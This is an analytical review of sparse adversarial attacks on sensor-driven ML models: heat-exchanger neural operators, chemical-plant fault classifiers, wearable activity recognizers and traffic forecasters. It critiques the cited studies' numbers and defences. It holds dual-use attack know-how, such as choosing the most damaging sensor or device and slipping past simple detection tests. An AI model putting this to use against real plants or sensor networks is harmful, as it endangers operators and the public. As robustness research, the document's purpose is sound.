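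The 37–63% range covers the largest error recorded for each model across all numbers of altered inputs: 37.0% for POD-DeepONet, 38.3% for MIMONet, 47.7% for NOMAD and 62.8% for S-DeepONet. NOMAD's error passed 40% only when the attacker altered five or ten inputs, and S-DeepONet's only with three or more, so errors above 40% required control of 3–10% of the inputs. POD-DeepONet's maximum could well come from a single input, since its errors stay near 37% however many inputs the attacker alters.

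The 1.5% error is also a doubtful starting point. Roy and colleagues computed it on predictions in physical units, in which every pressure in the training data lies between 98,450 and 102,380 pascals. Successful attacks at the 30% threshold changed the pressure field by 51–73% on average. In physical units, that would be a change of at least 50,000 pascals, about thirteen times the range in the training data. The attack errors were therefore almost certainly computed on outputs rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If so, the reported 25- to 42-fold increase compares errors measured on two different scales.

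A follow-up paper, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026), reports that attacks altering fewer than 1% of inputs succeed over 98% of the time on all four models. In the original results, however, single-input attacks on NOMAD succeeded in only 87% of cases, even at the lowest threshold. The results suggest that one well-chosen input usually shifts the predicted fields by 10–30%, which is still a large effect for 1% of the inputs.

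### The effective perturbation dimension

To explain why the models differ, Roy and colleagues measure how evenly each one spreads its sensitivity. With thousands of outputs, the sensitivity sᵢ to input i is the L2 norm of the change in all outputs per unit change in that input. In matrix terms, it is the length of column i of the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the slope of every output with respect to every input. The effective perturbation dimension is

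d_eff = (sum of sᵢ)² / (sum of sᵢ²).

d_eff ranges from 1, when one input has all the sensitivity, to n, when all n inputs have equal sensitivity. For the 100-sensor example, it is 46²/139.6, or about 15.2. The formula is older. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) calls it "numerical sparsity" and uses it in place of a count of nonzero entries, which can jump when an entry changes from zero to a tiny value.

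The dimension gives a floor for the damage ratio of the best single-input attack. Let s₁ be the largest sensitivity. Since no sᵢ exceeds s₁,

s₁ × (sum of sᵢ) ≥ sum of sᵢ².

Dividing both sides by the sum of sᵢ and by the square root of the sum of sᵢ² gives

s₁ / √(sum of sᵢ²) ≥ 1/√d_eff.

The left side is the damage ratio if every input has the same limit ε on its change and the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal, meaning that different inputs change the output fields in unrelated ways. The squares of the effects then add, so full control does damage of ε × √(sum of sᵢ²). The same ratio applies to a single-output model when all inputs share one L2 limit.

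In the 100-sensor example, the floor is 1/√15.2, or 25.7%, while the actual ratio is 84.6%. A low dimension guarantees that one input can do much of the damage, but this can still happen when the dimension is high.

The floor is much lower without orthogonality. If all inputs push the outputs in the same direction, their effects add up, and the floor falls from 1/√d_eff to 1/d_eff, or from 18% to 3% when d_eff is 32. Roy and colleagues report that the columns are nearly orthogonal on average, with a mean cosine similarity below 0.05. But a low average over thousands of pairs doesn't rule out a few important inputs that push the outputs in similar directions, and S-DeepONet seems to have some. Successful attacks on a single flux value changed its output by 16.4% on average, and those on three flux values changed it by 42.9%, which is 2.6 times as much. Three orthogonal inputs with equal limits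 could do at most √3, or about 1.7, times the damage of the best one. The two averages cover different test cases, so this is only a rough check.

### Concentration and magnitude

Concentration alone does not determine how vulnerable a model is. With three altered inputs, attacks succeed in 94.5% of cases on S-DeepONet but in only 25.2% on POD-DeepONet, even though POD-DeepONet is the most concentrated of the four models. Its dimension is 1.02, compared with 4.35 for S-DeepONet and about 32 for the other two.

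Roy and colleagues resolve this with a second factor. To first order, and with orthogonal columns, the damage of the best attack on k inputs is a product:

damage = [ε × √(sum of sᵢ²) / size of the original output] × [share of full-control damage that k inputs can do].

The first factor is the magnitude of the model's sensitivity and the second is its concentration. According to the researchers, POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is extremely concentrated but low in magnitude, because its output can only be a mixture of 32 smooth patterns per field. An attack can change the mixture, but it can't produce the large local distortions that appear in the other models. S-DeepONet has no such restriction, and its sensitivity is concentrated enough that an attacker can exploit most of it through three inputs.

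The first factor requires the L2 norm of the sensitivities, but Roy and colleagues mostly report their mean. A mean over 102 inputs is bound to be low if the model ignores 100 of them. The L2 norm follows from the published figures, as 102 times the mean divided by √d_eff:

| Model | d_eff | Floor for one input | Mean sensitivity | Implied L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 99% | 0.0003 | 0.030 |
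| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 48% | 0.0008 | 0.039 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 18% | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 18% | 0.0023 | 0.042 |

By the mean, POD-DeepONet is about an eighth as sensitive as MIMONet. By the L2 norm, it is nearly three-quarters as sensitive. (One appendix gives the same four figures as L2 norms instead of means. They can't be both, and the single-input results fit the means better.)

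Most of the paradox then disappears, because with one altered input POD-DeepONet is the most damaged of the four models at both the 20% and 30% thresholds, as a dimension near 1 would predict. It is unusual only in that altering more inputs adds almost no damage. Its sensitivity to each flux value is about 10⁻¹², so an attacker who controls the two inlet readings has, to first order, as much control over its output as one who controls all 102 inputs.

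The restriction to 32 patterns limits the shape of the errors but may not limit their size, because the network can still predict a very large amount of one pattern. Roy and colleagues' formal bound for POD-DeepONet depends on how strongly the inputs affect the amount of each pattern, and it doesn't include the number of patterns. The restriction may still help in practice, but it isn't needed to explain the success rates. The success rates are also only a rough test of the two-factor formula, because Roy and colleagues state its predictions for the four models only as "high", "moderate" or "low".

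### Why the inlet readings dominate

Every successful single-input attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet altered the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature, as did 79% of those on S-DeepONet. This is partly because the inlet velocity physically affects the flow everywhere, while a single flux value describes one hundredth of the wall.

Another reason is that the training data contain few independent quantities. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the same set of 1,546 simulations, in which only the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the amplitude of the heat flux vary. The flux profile is always half a sine wave, so its amplitude determines all 100 flux inputs. The inlet velocity is therefore one of only three independent quantities, and an attacker who compromises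 it controls far more than 1% of the information that the model receives.

Because of this redundancy, the network's design can also determine which flux inputs matter. The training data show how the flow responds when the whole profile rises or falls, but the 100 flux values always move together, so many ways of dividing that response among them fit the data equally well. POD-DeepONet learned to make no use of the flux and still reached an error of 1.5%, which suggests that the flux has little effect on pressure and velocity in these simulations. S-DeepONet had almost the same accuracy but depended heavily on the last few flux values.

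All four models learned from the same data, so these differences suggest that architecture is a cause of unequal influence. They don't quite prove it, because Roy and colleagues repeated the attacks with several random seeds but don't report whether retraining a model from new starting weights would give the same ranking of inputs.

### Why the last flux values dominate in S-DeepONet

S-DeepONet reads the flux profile with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates a memory after each value. The new memory is a weighted average of the old memory and some new content:

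new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × new content,

where the network computes z, between 0 and 1, separately at each step and for each entry of the memory. Only the memory after the hundredth value reaches the rest of the model. If z were always 0.1, each step would keep 90% of the old memory, and after 99 further steps only 0.003% of the first value's direct contribution would remain. The last value would lose nothing.

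Among the flux inputs, the search mostly altered the last three, and the correlation between an input's sensitivity and how often the search chose it was 0.99. The black-box attack therefore found the same sensitive inputs that the Jacobian shows.

Other networks that read their input in order can have the same weakness. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mamba, which also carries a memory along a sequence, classified images cut into 1,024 pieces. Adding random noise to the last 32 pieces reduced classification accuracy by 81.24%, compared with only 2.30% for the first 32.

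However, attacking early in a sequence can sometimes do more damage than attacking the end. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests agents that use a recurrent model of their surroundings to choose actions. Altering what the agent saw in the first half of an episode generally did more damage than altering the same number of frames in the second half. Unlike S-DeepONet, which produces its output only once, after the last value, such an agent acts on its memory at every step, so an early error can lead to bad actions whose effects last after the attack has stopped.

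Recurrence can't be the whole explanation for the heat exchanger either. NOMAD and MIMONet have no recurrent part, yet three-input attacks on them also tended to alter flux values near both ends of the profile. The likely reason is the attack budget. Roy and colleagues used a single mean and standard deviation for all 100 flux points, so an altered value must lie between 6.3 and 18.9 kilowatts per square metre anywhere in the profile. The profile is half a sine wave, so its values are close to zero at the ends. An attacker can therefore raise an end value by up to three standard deviations, further than any value in the middle can move, and to a level that never occurred there in the training data.

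Roy and colleagues argue that altered inputs stay within the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training cases. This is true if the attack changes only the inlet velocity. But a profile with a few altered points lies outside the hull, even if each value is ordinary by itself, because the training profiles are half sine waves of the same length, and any weighted average of those is another half sine wave.

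### A wrong reading or a wrong model

The measured damage is how far the attack moves the model's prediction from its original one. This is the right measure for an operator who relies on the model, because the real exchanger hasn't changed but the display now shows the wrong flow. But it doesn't show that the model is at fault, since even a perfect solver would compute the wrong flow if given a false inlet velocity.

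Roy and colleagues also prove that as a model's outputs and slopes both approach those of the true system, the damage an attacker can do through one input approaches ε times the true system's largest sensitivity. They present this as an impossibility result, because greater accuracy can't remove the vulnerability. Some of the damage is therefore the correct response to a false reading.

To separate the two, one can run the solver on the altered input and compare its answer with the model's. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam do this for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow in one dimension, with 64 input points. Their attack isn't very sparse, since it adds a smooth bump that covers about 30% of the points. An ordinary model had an error of 3.27% on unaltered inputs and 12.15% under attack, so in this case at least, most of the error came from the model itself.

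They then tried two defences. One repeatedly attacks the model during training and adds the most damaging inputs to the training data, with the solver's answers as labels. The other passes the 64 inputs through a layer of 32 numbers, which should filter out unusual shapes. Together, the defences lowered the error to 1.21% on unaltered inputs and 0.83% under attack. The second figure is suspiciously low, because the attacker can choose a bump of size zero, so the worst error under attack can't be lower than the error on the same inputs unaltered. Either the test cases differed or the search missed stronger attacks. The results also come from single runs, with the same kind of attack in training and testing.

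Nobody has published this comparison for the heat exchanger. The attacks on the inlet readings probably exploit a largely real physical dependence. If so, a better model would help little, and the inlet sensors would need protection. The flux attacks on S-DeepONet look more like the result of a fault in the model, because another model reached nearly the same accuracy without using the flux.

### Gradient attacks, full control and detection

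Roy and colleagues considered full-control attacks only in theory and didn't measure one, so the damage ratios for these models are estimates from sensitivities at the unaltered inputs. Their comparison with PGD, the gradient attack that Godfrey and colleagues used on images, also allows only 1, 3, 5 or 10 altered inputs.

At the 30% threshold, with three inputs, evolutionary search succeeded on S-DeepONet in 94% of cases and PGD in 6%. On POD-DeepONet, the search succeeded in 34% of cases and PGD in at most 6%. But on NOMAD with ten inputs, PGD did better, at 82% against 66%. A careful tester would run both, as in the combined attacks on image classifiers. PGD's poor results on POD-DeepONet may also be due more to the attack than to the model, since its success rate fell from 6% to zero when it could alter three inputs instead of one.

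The detection test flags a prediction that lies more than three standard deviations from the model's usual outputs. All successful single-input attacks passed it. With three altered inputs, the share of successful attacks that passed fell to 28% on POD-DeepONet, 9% on MIMONet, and zero on NOMAD and S-DeepONet. With ten, none passed on any model. The attacks that caused errors of 48% and 63% were on NOMAD and S-DeepONet and needed at least three inputs. This simple test caught every such attack on those two models. The abstract nevertheless describes the attacks as "completely undetectable" by standard validation metrics.

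Single-input attacks probably escape detection because a false but ordinary inlet velocity makes the model predict the flow for a different, ordinary operating state. To catch them, a detector would have to compare the inlet reading with those from other sensors.

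## Fault classifiers and wearable devices: one source against all

A fault classifier takes the readings from a plant's instruments and labels them as normal operation or one of several known faults. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, fooled such classifiers by altering a single variable. They report that this worked nearly as often as a gradient attack on every variable for one dataset, and more often for another. The comparison is less fair than it looks, so these results don't establish that an attacker would gain nothing from controlling the other variables.

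### One variable at a time

The Tennessee Eastman process is a standard benchmark with 52 variables, modelled on a chemical plant. Zhuo and colleagues used 21 of its faults plus normal operation, with about 500 samples of each. Their other dataset, Steel Plates, uses 27 variables to describe 1,941 surface defects of seven types.

The attack is black-box. For each sample, the attacker tries altering each variable on its own and succeeds if any of these changes makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Each change is limited to a percentage of the variable's own reading, on a scale where every variable runs from 0 to 1. A 10% limit lets the attacker move a reading of 0.8 by 0.08, but a reading of 0.1 by only 0.01.

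The neural network in the test was more accurate than the two older kinds of classifier, but easier to fool. It classified 75.8% of the Tennessee Eastman samples correctly before the attack. The attack succeeded on 36.5% of those samples with a 10% limit and 62.6% with a 20% limit, reducing the network's accuracy to about 48% and 28%.

Like most of the pixel attacks, this one can alter a different input for each sample. This matters because some variables are much easier to exploit than others. Variables 17 and 48 were the easiest, and variables 3 and 26 were among the hardest. For one fault, the network's loss was about ten times as sensitive to variable 48 as to variable 2.

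The study has no random baseline, but one of its figures allows a rough estimate. For an average sample of fault 4, an attacker could make the network output fault 11 by changing any one of nearly 31 variables, if they could set it anywhere in its range. An attacker who controlled one gauge chosen at random would therefore have about a 60% chance of causing that error. Zhuo and colleagues single out this pair of faults as very vulnerable, so the chance would usually be lower for other pairs.

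The success rates also depend on how well the classifier recognised each fault before the attack. Faults 15, 16 and 21 were the easiest to disguise, and the network already had trouble recognising them in unaltered data. Samples of these faults lie close to a decision boundary, so a small change is enough to get them misclassified.

### Whether the all-variable attack was strong enough

Zhuo and colleagues compared their attack with PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input by the same amount in the harmful direction. For a fair comparison, they gave all the attacks the same limit on L2 distance.

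But PGD could also have changed just one variable, so its lower success on the Steel Plates data means it failed to find available attacks, as did the search on the heat exchanger.

Equal steps are one likely reason, because they use an L2 limit inefficiently when sensitivities are unequal. In the example with 100 sensors, an L2 limit of ε lets an equal-step attack move each sensor by ε/√100, or 0.1ε, which does 4.6ε of damage. Moving only the strongest sensor, by the full ε, does 10ε. With n variables, equal steps do more damage than changing the best single variable only if the sensitivities add up to more than √n times the largest one. The threshold is 7.2 times for the Tennessee Eastman data and 5.2 times for Steel Plates. Zhuo and colleagues describe PGD as a repeated form of FGSM, so it may have had the same problem.

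The one-variable attack also has the advantage, familiar from image classifiers, of checking the classifier's actual answer for each variable it tries.

A shared L2 limit favours sparse attacks. Giving each variable its own limit would show how much an attacker gains from access to the other 51, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Its results show that altering one variable, chosen separately for each sample, is often enough to change the diagnosis.

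To defend the network, Zhuo and colleagues trained it on samples in which they had altered only the half of the variables with the largest gradients. This made one-variable attacks less successful and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered data, by 0.63% on Tennessee Eastman. Training on FGSM attacks protected the network better against large changes but left it 2.27% less accurate than training on the half-altered samples did.

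Several variables can come from one sensor. Most of the Steel Plates variables describe the image of a defect, and they include both its area in pixels and the logarithm of that area. An attacker who controls the camera controls all of these variables. Changing the area but not its logarithm would produce an inconsistent record, which a simple check would catch.

### One wearable device out of three

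Wearable sensors are grouped by device, so an attacker who compromises one device gets all of its readings. In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) attacked a model that recognises 12 activities, such as walking, cycling and lying down. The MHealth dataset it uses was recorded from ten people who wore devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. The chest device supplies five channels, three for acceleration and two for the heart's electrical signal. The other two devices supply nine each, from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer.

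The attacker knows the model but controls only the ankle device and can't see the readings from the other two. The attacker first trains a second network, the generator, which uses the ankle readings to produce changes to them that should make the model report a chosen wrong activity. This training requires example readings from all three devices. Kurniawan and colleagues trained the generator on either the true readings of the two people under attack or guesses from an estimator trained on data from three or five other people.

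With the true readings, more than half of the attacks succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities. Every attempt to pass off raising the arms as bending the knees worked. With guessed readings, the success rate fell, and it fell further when the estimator was trained on data from three people instead of five.

The drop depended on the target activity. With the three-person estimator, most attempts to get raised arms classified as walking still succeeded, but most attempts to get them classified as jogging or jumping failed. In the walking attacks, the altered ankle readings contributed most to the wrong answer. Other attacks relied on the unaltered chest and wrist readings to move the model's output toward the target, so the attacker needed to know roughly what those readings were. A first-order estimate of damage leaves out this difficulty of partial control because it assumes that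 the attacker knows the gradient at the actual input.

The ankle was also the best device to compromise. A model using the ankle device alone recognised every activity at least 88% of the time. One using the wrist device alone recognised walking 53% of the time, and one using the chest device alone recognised standing and sitting about half the time.

### A model that can leave out a device

In a follow-up preprint, *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023) attacked each of the three devices in turn. They also changed the model so that it could run without any chosen group of inputs, and called this a feature-removable model.

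The new model sets the excluded inputs to zero and multiplies the rest by the total number of inputs divided by the number still in use. It gives each activity a separate probability, so two activities can both score highly when data from the remaining sensors doesn't distinguish them. During training, the researchers excluded inputs at random and penalised the model 20 times as heavily for missing the true activity as for adding a false one.

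The table gives plain averages of the published success rates over all 132 pairs of true and target activities.

| Device under attack | Channels | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle | 9 | 83% |
| Wrist | 9 | 53% |
| Chest | 5 | 43% |
| One device at random | 5 or 9 | 60% |
| Best device for each pair | 5 or 9 | 92% |

The ankle and wrist devices supply the same number of channels, so the 30-point gap between them must come from what the channels measure and how the model uses them. An attacker who always picks the ankle does 23 points better than one who gets a random device.

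These rates need some caution because an attack counts as a success if the target activity's probability exceeds 0.60, even if the model also gives the true activity a high probability. Most of the individual rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests each comes from only about ten attacks. Also, 17 of the 132 ankle attacks never worked, although the earlier study reported success above 50% for every pair. One probable reason is that the earlier generator trained on data from the people under attack, whereas the later one trained on data from the other eight people.

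Neither study attacked all three devices together, so there is no damage ratio.

### Finding the compromised device

The defender can also use the feature-removable model to find the compromised device. The defender runs the model with all devices and notes every activity with a probability above a threshold α, then leaves out each device in turn and flags it if the probability of any of those activities falls by more than β.

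Once the defender leaves out the compromised device, the attacker can't influence the model's output, so any wrong answer that device caused should disappear. With suitable thresholds, the method missed fewer than 3% of attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 6% of unaltered recordings.

The method was less precise at identifying the compromised device. It flagged that device 92% of the time, but only 72% of the devices it flagged were compromised. In the worst example, where the attacker used the chest device to make lying down look like bending the knees, that share was 22%. Kurniawan and colleagues accept this because they see the method as a prompt to inspect a device, and a missed attack is worse than an unnecessary inspection.

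The test covered only successful attacks on one device. If an attacker controlled two devices, leaving out one would not remove the other's false readings, and the wrong answer might remain.

### Criticality

Leaving out a compromised device helps only if the others can do its job. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, measure this with a quantity they call criticality. For a group of sensors g and two activities i and j,

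criticality = average probability that the model gives to j, without g, when the true activity is i.

A value near 1 means the model can't rule out j without those sensors. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. Without the ankle device, the model gave climbing stairs an average probability of 0.91 when the person was walking. Without the wrist device, it gave standing 0.97 when the person was sitting. The order of the activities matters, because the model without the wrist device gave sitting only 0.05 when the person was standing.

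Criticality measures the damage from losing a device, which can be very different from the damage from an attacker altering its readings. When the wearer is lying down, every device has a criticality of 0.00 for every other activity, so the model can easily do without any one of them. Yet an attacker who controlled the ankle device could make the model report any of eight other activities, out of 11, every time. The other two devices carried enough information to identify lying down, but the false ankle readings overrode them.

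Criticality should also predict where the search for the compromised device fails, but the published figures don't fit. If the model already gives the target activity a probability of 0.97 without the wrist device, leaving that device out can lower the probability by at most 0.03, too little to detect with a β of 0.1. Yet the method found the wrist device every time when the attack turned sitting into standing, where the criticality is 0.97. It did worst, at 79%, when the attack turned standing into sitting, where the criticality is 0.05. Separate training runs or a transposed table could explain the mismatch. The criticality table also has identical rows for the ankle and chest devices when the person is standing or sitting, which may be a copying error.

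### Devices, channels and time steps

The model receives 500 time steps (ten seconds of data) from each of 23 channels, or 11,500 numbers in total. The control fraction for the same attack can vary greatly depending on the unit used to count inputs.

| What the attacker controls | Share of 3 devices | Share of 23 channels | Share of 500 time steps | Share of 11,500 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
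| Ankle device, all ten seconds | 33% | 39% | 100% | 39% |
| Chest device, all ten seconds | 33% | 22% | 100% | 22% |
| Ankle accelerometer, all ten seconds | part of one device | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| Ankle device, one second | 33% | 39% | 10% | 3.9% |
| All devices, one second | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A paper could therefore report a one-second attack on the ankle device as control of either 39% or 3.9% of the inputs. The device is the natural unit for deciding which hardware to protect, because an attacker who has compromised one can usually alter all its channels for as long as they like.

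The meaning of a random baseline also depends on whether the attacker controls single numbers or whole devices. With a separate limit on each number, changing a random 39% of the 11,500 numbers would usually do about 39% of the full damage, as with image pixels. The ankle device supplies the same share of the numbers, but compromising it could do far more or far less damage. A study that picks individual numbers at random would therefore miss most of the difference in damage between devices.

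*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, divides the MHealth channels into eight sensors and attacks them one at a time. It reports success rates of 99.83% for accelerometers, 97–99% for gyroscopes and 91–96% for magnetometers. These rates are higher than those of the Osaka attacks on whole devices, although each of these sensors supplies only three of the 23 channels.

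But the preprint's attacker has other advantages. The attack uses the model's gradient at the current input, which requires knowing the readings from every device. It could also make changes of up to 0.6, three times the limit for the plain PGD attack it reportedly beats. The ranking of sensors is doubtful too, because the abstract calls accelerometers the most vulnerable, while the introduction says heart sensors and single-axis sensors are more vulnerable than multi-axis motion sensors.

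Time steps can differ as much as devices in how useful they are to an attacker. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) compares attacks on models that recognise activities from changes in Wi-Fi signals. Attacks that processed a whole activity at once concentrated their changes on a few critical time steps. Attacks that used only past steps, as an attacker must when altering signals live, spread their changes more evenly.

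## Traffic forecasts: attacks on a few road sensors

A traffic forecasting model takes the latest readings from every sensor in a road network and predicts the speed or flow at each one, often up to an hour ahead. A false reading can spoil the forecast for its own road, for neighbouring roads, or for much of the city, and the average error across the network doesn't show which roads were affected.

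### How one reading reaches other forecasts

Recent traffic forecasting models are mostly graph neural networks. Each sensor is a node in a graph, and links join sensors on connected or nearby roads. Each layer replaces a node's numbers with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. After one layer, a node's numbers depend on its neighbours' readings, and after two they also depend on the readings of its neighbours' neighbours.

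Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, prove that in a network with L such layers, a false reading can't affect a forecast more than L links away. Within that distance, the change in the forecast for node i is at most a constant times

sum of wᵢₕ × |uₕ| over all nodes h,

where uₕ is the change to the reading at h, and wᵢₕ is the combined weight of all the L-step routes from h to i. Most traffic models have three layers or fewer. When the researchers attacked a single sensor, the effect fell mainly on that sensor and on those one or two links away.

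The 207 Los Angeles detectors in their data have 14 links each on average, so a typical sensor could have up to 196 others within two links, though overlapping neighbourhoods make the true number smaller. The 179 Hong Kong roads have only two links each, which puts about four others within that distance. Some forecasters also feed their predictions back in to predict the next time step, which extends the reach by another L links each time. Others, such as Graph WaveNet, learn extra links between sensors that the road map doesn't connect.

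The share of damage exceeds the share of sensors attacked when other forecasts depend heavily on the attacked readings, usually because they have few others to draw on. Suppose ten sensors are all linked to one another, and each forecast is the plain average of the sensor's own reading and its neighbours'. Each reading makes up a tenth of every forecast. An attacker who controls one sensor affects all ten forecasts but, under a per-sensor limit, does only 10% of the damage of full control, so spreading a false reading over many forecasts doesn't by itself increase the average damage. Now suppose one sensor is a hub linked to the other nine, which have no links among themselves. The hub's reading makes up half of each of the other nine forecasts and a tenth of its own, or 4.6 forecasts out of ten, so controlling the hub alone does 46% of the full damage.

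### One sensor out of 200

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, attacked a single sensor and measured the error across the whole network. Their attacker knows the model but not the future speeds, which an ordinary gradient attack needs to work out what would make the forecast worse. The attacker replaces the missing speeds with the opposite of current conditions. If a sensor's latest speed is above the dataset's mean, the attacker aims for a forecast of the lowest speed in the data, and otherwise for the highest.

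To find the weakest sensor, the method first computes one fixed set of changes that does damage when applied to all sensors together. It then applies the change to one sensor at a time, leaves the others unaltered, and counts the forecasts that are wrong by more than 5 km/h. It combines each sensor's counts over time into one weakness score. A genetic search starting from the ten sensors with the most links found the same sensor as testing every one, in about 40% less time. Finally, the method computes new changes for that sensor alone.

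The table shows results for forecasts 15 minutes ahead on a Californian network of 200 sensors. Each entry is the relative rise in average percentage error, followed in brackets by the number of sensors whose error rose by more than 30%.

| Attack | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest sensor, up to 15 km/h | 15.2% (17) | 16.7% (22) | 15.5% (21) |
| Most connected sensor, up to 15 km/h | 4.5% (3) | 4.7% (3) | 5.7% (2) |
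| Weakest sensor, random noise of the same size | 1.7% (0) | 2.3% (0) | 2.1% (0) |
| All sensors, 2 km/h | 15.4% | 15.6% | 16.2% |
| All sensors, 3 km/h | 27.3% | 24.4% | 25.8% |

This is the basis for the paper's claim that accuracy drops by at least 15% and about 10% of sensors are severely affected. The drop is relative, so an average error of 4% would rise to only about 4.6%, but that is still a large effect from attacking 0.5% of the sensors.

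The most connected sensor was a much poorer target. Liu and colleagues suggest that its neighbours protect it because the network averages over them. The ten-sensor example suggests a related reason, which is that a sensor with many links in a dense part of the graph contributes little to each forecast it reaches.

The all-sensor attacks had much smaller limits, so the table gives no damage ratio. If damage grew in proportion to the limit, changing every sensor's reading by up to 15 km/h would raise the error by roughly 115–140%, and attacking the weakest sensor alone would do 11–14% of that damage. This probably overstates the single-sensor share, because the all-sensor attack takes only one gradient step and its damage grew faster than its limit between 2 and 3 km/h in all three models. But the estimated share would have to be more than 20 times too high for that sensor to do no more than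 an equal share of the damage.

Damage depended strongly on the limit. On a second network, of 100 Los Angeles sensors, error rose by more than 30% at no more than 1 sensor with a limit of 5 km/h, 1–4 sensors at 10 km/h, 17–26 at 15 km/h and 38–40 at 20 km/h. Part of this jump comes from the 30% threshold, since error had already risen by at least 5% at 42–51 sensors with the lowest limit. The researchers chose 15 km/h because speeds in the data often vary by that much.

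### Choosing sensors by node saliency

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) lets an attacker alter readings from 10% of the sensors, and which sensors are attacked can change over time. The paper's main attacker knows the model but not the future speeds or the latest readings.

1. The attacker estimates the latest readings by running the forecaster on earlier ones.
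2. The attacker makes surrogate labels to stand in for the future speeds. These are the model's own forecasts plus a little random noise. Without the noise, forecast and label would coincide at the start and the gradient would give no useful direction.
3. In a trial run, the attacker alters all the sensors and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every reading. The gradients are averages over a batch of 64 samples. The attacker sets negative values to zero and takes the L2 norm of what remains for each sensor, which is its time-dependent node saliency.
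4. The attacker ranks the sensors by this score and keeps the top 10%.
5. Starting again from the estimated readings, the attacker moves only the chosen sensors, by 0.1 at a time in the harmful direction, on a scale where speeds run from 0 to 1. After each of five such moves, the attacker cuts back any change larger than 0.5.

Setting negative gradients to zero is an odd choice, because the attack can lower readings. A negative gradient means that lowering the reading would increase the loss, so a sensor that is dangerous only when its reading falls gets a score of zero. The limit of 0.5 is also very loose. It is half the whole range of speeds, yet the paper describes the changes as imperceptible.

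The next table gives the average error, in miles per hour, over all 325 sensors of the San Francisco Bay Area network when 10% of them are under attack. Betweenness ranks a sensor by how many shortest routes pass through it. PageRank ranks a sensor higher if its neighbours are well connected.

| Forecaster | No attack | Random | Most links | Betweenness | PageRank | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
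| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.16 | 4.86 | 6.13 |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 5.79 | 6.39 | 6.97 | 9.61 | 9.34 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.25 | 5.23 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.47 | 4.93 | 5.65 | 4.80 | 14.96 |

The headline figure of 67.8% degradation comes from the Graph WaveNet row, where the error roughly tripled, from 1.98 to 6.13. The percentage is calculated as 1 − 1.98/6.13.

Attacking randomly chosen sensors already causes most of the damage to Graph WaveNet. The saliency column shows more damage mostly because it also uses a better method of computing the changes. With that method, random sensors gave an error of 5.90 and salient ones 6.13. With the plain method, salient sensors gave 4.60, less than random ones. When the attacker knew the true future speeds and every selection rule used the same method, saliency gave 6.47 and the other rules 6.15 to 6.17. On the Los Angeles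 network, the main version of the attack raised the error from 6.35 to 7.72, slightly less than plain changes to random sensors, which raised it to 7.89.

Among the other models, the choice of sensors made almost no difference for ASTGCN, while for MTGNN the attack on salient sensors raised the error nearly four times as much as the attack on random ones. MTGNN learns its own links between sensors, so it may have come to rely on a few that wouldn't stand out on a road map. But the better method may account for some of that gap.

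Liu and colleagues also varied the attacked share from 0 to 40%. The advantage of choosing sensors by saliency shrank as the attacker gained more of them, which is expected because every rule picks the same set at 100%. They never ran the attack with full control, so the damage ratio is unknown. When they raised the limit on each change towards 0.9, the damage rose, levelled off and fell slightly. They attribute this to large changes being cut back. A simpler explanation is that five moves of 0.1 can't shift a reading by more than 0.5, so a limit above that would make no difference unless they also changed the moves.

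Their theorem bounds the squared change in the model's output by

(λβC)^(2L) × ε² × η,

where η is the number of attacked sensors, ε the limit, C the largest number of links at any sensor, L the number of layers, and λ and β describe the model's weights and activation function. The bound rises with the number of sensors and with the density of the graph. It is the same for any η sensors, so it can't explain why some are worse to lose than others. It is also very loose: with 14 links and two layers, the factor C^(2L) alone is 38,416.

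Zhu and colleagues limit their black-box attack by the total number of links the attacked sensors have, rather than by the number of sensors. Within this budget, the attacker picks the sensors with the highest estimated effect per link. The best sets were scattered over the network, because neighbouring sensors would disturb many of the same forecasts. Damage rose with the budget, but by less and less. They found Hong Kong more vulnerable than Los Angeles and suggest this is because its traffic changes more sharply. The way the budget is defined may matter as much, since a budget of 50 links covers about 25 average sensors in Hong Kong and only three or four in Los Angeles.

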